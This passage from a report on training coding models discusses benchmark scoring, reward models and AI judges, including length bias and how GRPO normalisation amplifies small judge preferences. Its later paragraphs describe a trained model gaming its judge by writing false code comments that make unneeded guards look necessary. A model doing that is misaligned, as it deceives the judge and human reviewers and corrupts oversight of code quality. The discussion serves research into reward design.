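A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for smaller faults, so a score of 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the patches. Cognition's model came sixth of the eight on the new version, which is some evidence that the company didn't design the benchmark to favor it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that one newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, came within 0.5 points of another, GPT-6.2 Astra, on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost.

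FrontierCode 2.0 also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the request doesn't state but that an agent could infer. For example, a request may mention a bug in one place when the same bug occurs in a similar place, and a thorough agent fixes both. A simple penalty on edit size would discourage the second fix if the tests covered only the first. Criteria written for a particular task can require the second fix and still limit the size of the patch.

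The same detail makes such criteria impractical to write for a large training run. At 40 hours per task, 4,500 tasks would take 180,000 hours, or about 90 people working for a year. The criteria also cover only what their writers thought of. An unneeded guard lowers the score only if it pushes the patch over a size limit or if one of the written questions concerns it.

### Reward models and AI judges

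A developer who wants reviews of tens of thousands of patches has to automate the reviewer. They can train a reward model on people's choices between programs, or ask a general language model to judge the patches. Xiaomi uses a grader that looks for unnecessary fallbacks, but DeepSeek avoided learned judges for R1's reasoning tasks.

The best-documented bias is a preference for length, which Singhal and colleagues found in reward models. Kadam's review cites other research that found it in AI judges too. These findings mostly concern text rather than programs. If they hold for code, a judge would tend to reward the extra checks, comments and classes that a developer would want it to penalise.

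A judge's slight bias can have a large effect when ordinary tests don't distinguish between attempts. Suppose all sixteen attempts at a task pass their tests. If the reward depends only on passing, the model learns nothing from them. But suppose a judge also scores the attempts, giving 0.82 to the eight with a redundant guard and 0.80 to the eight without. The average is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.01. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the guarded attempts get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. That is about as strong a push as the difference between passing and failing. The effect would be weaker with a real judge, whose scores would also vary for other reasons, or without the division.

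A judge may also prefer code that looks careful, as a human rater might when reading one function without its callers. A language model acting as the judge may make this worse if it shares the coding model's habits. The developers and the AI judge in the ParanoiaEval study knew which fact made a precaution unnecessary, but a judge used during training usually doesn't.

A researcher could measure this with ParanoiaEval's paired tasks by showing a judge, for each pair, two working patches that differ only in whether they include the guard. The judge should prefer the plain patch when the project rules out the failure and the guarded patch when it doesn't. If it prefers the guarded patch in both cases, it is rewarding code for looking careful.

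Access to the whole project would help a judge make that distinction, and so would narrow questions like those in FrontierCode. The answer to "Can this branch ever run?" depends less on taste than the answer to "Is this good code?" But if the judge is told to penalise fallbacks, the model could learn to leave out precautions that users need.

The model being trained can also sway the judge through comments in its code. A comment such as "the supplier's feed sometimes omits this field" makes a guard look necessary even if the comment is false. If such comments raise the score, training will make them more common, and the false ones will also mislead human reviewers. A developer can remove comments before judging, but this also removes the honest explanations that some guards need.

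A rising score from a judge is weak evidence by itself that a model's code has improved, because training would raise the score whether the code became better or only more appealing to that judge. Checking for improvement requires measurements from other sources, such as another judge's ratings, maintainers' decisions and tests of failure behaviour. Researchers who study code quality seldom take such measurements. Kadam reviewed 628 studies and found that only 70 measured any aspect of quality beyond the one targeted for improvement.
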